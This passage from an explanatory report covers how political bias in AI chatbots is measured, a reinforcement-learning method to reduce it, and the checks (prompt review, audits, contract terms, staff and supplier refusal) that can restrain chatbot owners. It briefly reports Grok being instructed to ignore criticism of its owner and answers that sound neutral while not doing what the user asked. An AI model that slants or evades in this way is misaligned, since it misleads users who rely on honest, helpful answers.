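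OpenAI estimated from real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers on non-political subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets. Politics took up about 5.75% of Claude's US conversations in the autumn of 2026. If it took up the same share of ChatGPT's answers, the rate of bias among political answers would be below 0.2%, which is still low. But people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, so 0.01% would be 250,000 answers a day.

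Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results from 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for each party's health policy. An AI grader checked whether the two answers in each pair were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

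The grader, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. So the two models applied different definitions of neutrality under the same instructions.

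Anthropic released the test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), so the company had a commercial reason to look neutral. But it also published the questions and the grader's instructions so that others could check the results, and reported that two competitors had scored higher.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its three 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI, could not find out how many pairs of mirrored prompts the score was based on or what had graded them (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). The site tested Sonnet and Haiku on 36 pairs of its own, and a judge from another company rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. This result is consistent with Anthropic's figure but supports it only weakly, because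 a model that failed on 8% of such pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, think tests like these miss much of the bias, because a chatbot can help both sides and still describe them differently. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It produced a long list of charges against Christianity itself, such as persecution and sexual shame. For Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack", criticised particular laws and extremist movements, and reminded the user that Muslims are diverse. Each answer is defensible alone, so the slant is visible only when the two are compared.

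They therefore measured two things, using 50 pairs of topics such as socialism and capitalism. Sentiment consistency is high if the framing is equally friendly or hostile to both sides. Helpfulness consistency is high if the model gives each side a substantial answer. A chatbot that hedges about everything scores well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user wants does the reverse. When the team gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about as much, so the combined score hardly changed.

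Their remedy is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For each topic, the team first generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer to serve as anchors. On the prompts about framing, the reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness,

where balance is highest for an answer midway between the anchors. Multiplication matters here. Suppose a perfectly balanced answer earns 1 for balance, but it is so evasive that it earns 0.1 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.1. A useful answer with a slight slant might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model can't do well by saying nothing. Other prompts rewarded helpfulness alone.

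The team applied this to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba that anyone can download, with about 500 prompts of each kind. The model that did the final scoring came from a different company than the model that had judged the training.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
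| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model did better than every leading model the team tested, though its result of 61.5% means the judge still found some slant in many pairs. On Anthropic's published test, which was not used in training, the model's score rose from 82% to 98%. Before training, the model's choices in hypothetical trade-offs between lives implied a lower value for every non-white group than for white people. Afterwards the implied values were much closer to equal, even though the training had been about politics.

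The gap between the two Grok models suggests how much can change between releases, though the study doesn't explain the gap. The method's main weakness is that it depends on the anchors. If the left-leaning anchor is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint will lean right, and the model will learn to treat it as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that their topics are mostly American and that they tested only single answers. The study makes it hard for a company to claim that nothing can be done about political slant, but the method only helps if the owner wants to remove that slant.

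### Restraining an owner who wants the bias

The simplest safeguard is to require a second person's approval for any change to a chatbot's instructions. This would probably have stopped both the xAI employee who told Grok to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump and the person who added the instruction about South Africa. xAI promised stricter checks after the second incident. But the rule can't restrain someone the reviewers work for, and no colleague could have refused Musk for long when he said he would "fix" an answer by morning.

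Publishing the prompt lets outsiders review it, which is how X users caught the line about Musk and Trump. This works on owners who would be embarrassed by what reviewers find. It failed with the instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI published itself. An owner can also bias the chatbot without changing the prompt, through fine-tuning or a different choice of sources, or can publish one prompt and run another. The published text also covers only the owner's version of the chatbot. Anthropic's standards for even-handedness, for example, apply to its own apps, and businesses that build on Claude may set it up to reflect their own views.

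Outside audits can catch what a prompt doesn't reveal, but they take more work as chatbots become more personal. In the last days before the midterms, a Princeton team had 160 people put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past chats switched on and off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that with memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.1 standard deviations. An auditor using a new account would have missed this. The analysis is preliminary. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

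But an auditor can't make anyone act on the results. OpenAI disputed Convovo's method, and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called, did not respond in time for TechCrunch's story. Audits restrain owners who care about their reputation or who face a regulator that will use the findings. An owner can avoid an audit by withdrawing old versions or blocking access.

A large buyer has more power than an auditor because it can stop paying. Under GSA's clause, a contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's output, so a federal customer might hear about a new slant before the public does. But the contractor first decides whether the change is material, and GSA has limited how much the contractor can lose. If the government cancels for cause, the contractor pays removal costs of up to 25% of the order, or $1 million on a $4 million order. Such terms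 could influence a company that depends on government work, but they don't help when the buyer wants the bias, as Chinese police forces did when they included Uyghur detection in their tenders. Ordinary users have to accept the owner's terms and can't negotiate their own.

Employees can refuse to do the work, resign, or tell a journalist. This is most effective when a project needs many specialists. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. A biased prompt is much harder for staff to block, because one willing person can write it in a few minutes. Staff can still make it public, and the risk of exposure may deter an owner more than the risk of refusal.

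Companies that supply an owner can also refuse service, and the best-known case is Microsoft's refusal of some services to an Israeli military unit. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft said its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services.

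The decision mattered because big technology companies rarely do this to an allied country's army. But Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and reported no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The company does not look at what customers store, so it depended on journalists and their sources to find out what the military was storing. Employees had been protesting against the contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them. It is hard to tell how much the protests contributed to the decision.

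It is also doubtful that the surveillance stopped. Unit 8200 reportedly moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August report, and intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

Gab also found new suppliers. In October 2018 a man who had posted on the site murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, and Gab's hosting company, domain registrar and payment services dropped it. It was back online in little more than a week. A supplier's refusal works best when there are few alternatives, as with the most advanced chips. Musk's companies own Grok, the data centres it runs on and the social network where it posts, so few suppliers could stop him. An owner with less money can download an open model, and the developer can't take back that copy.
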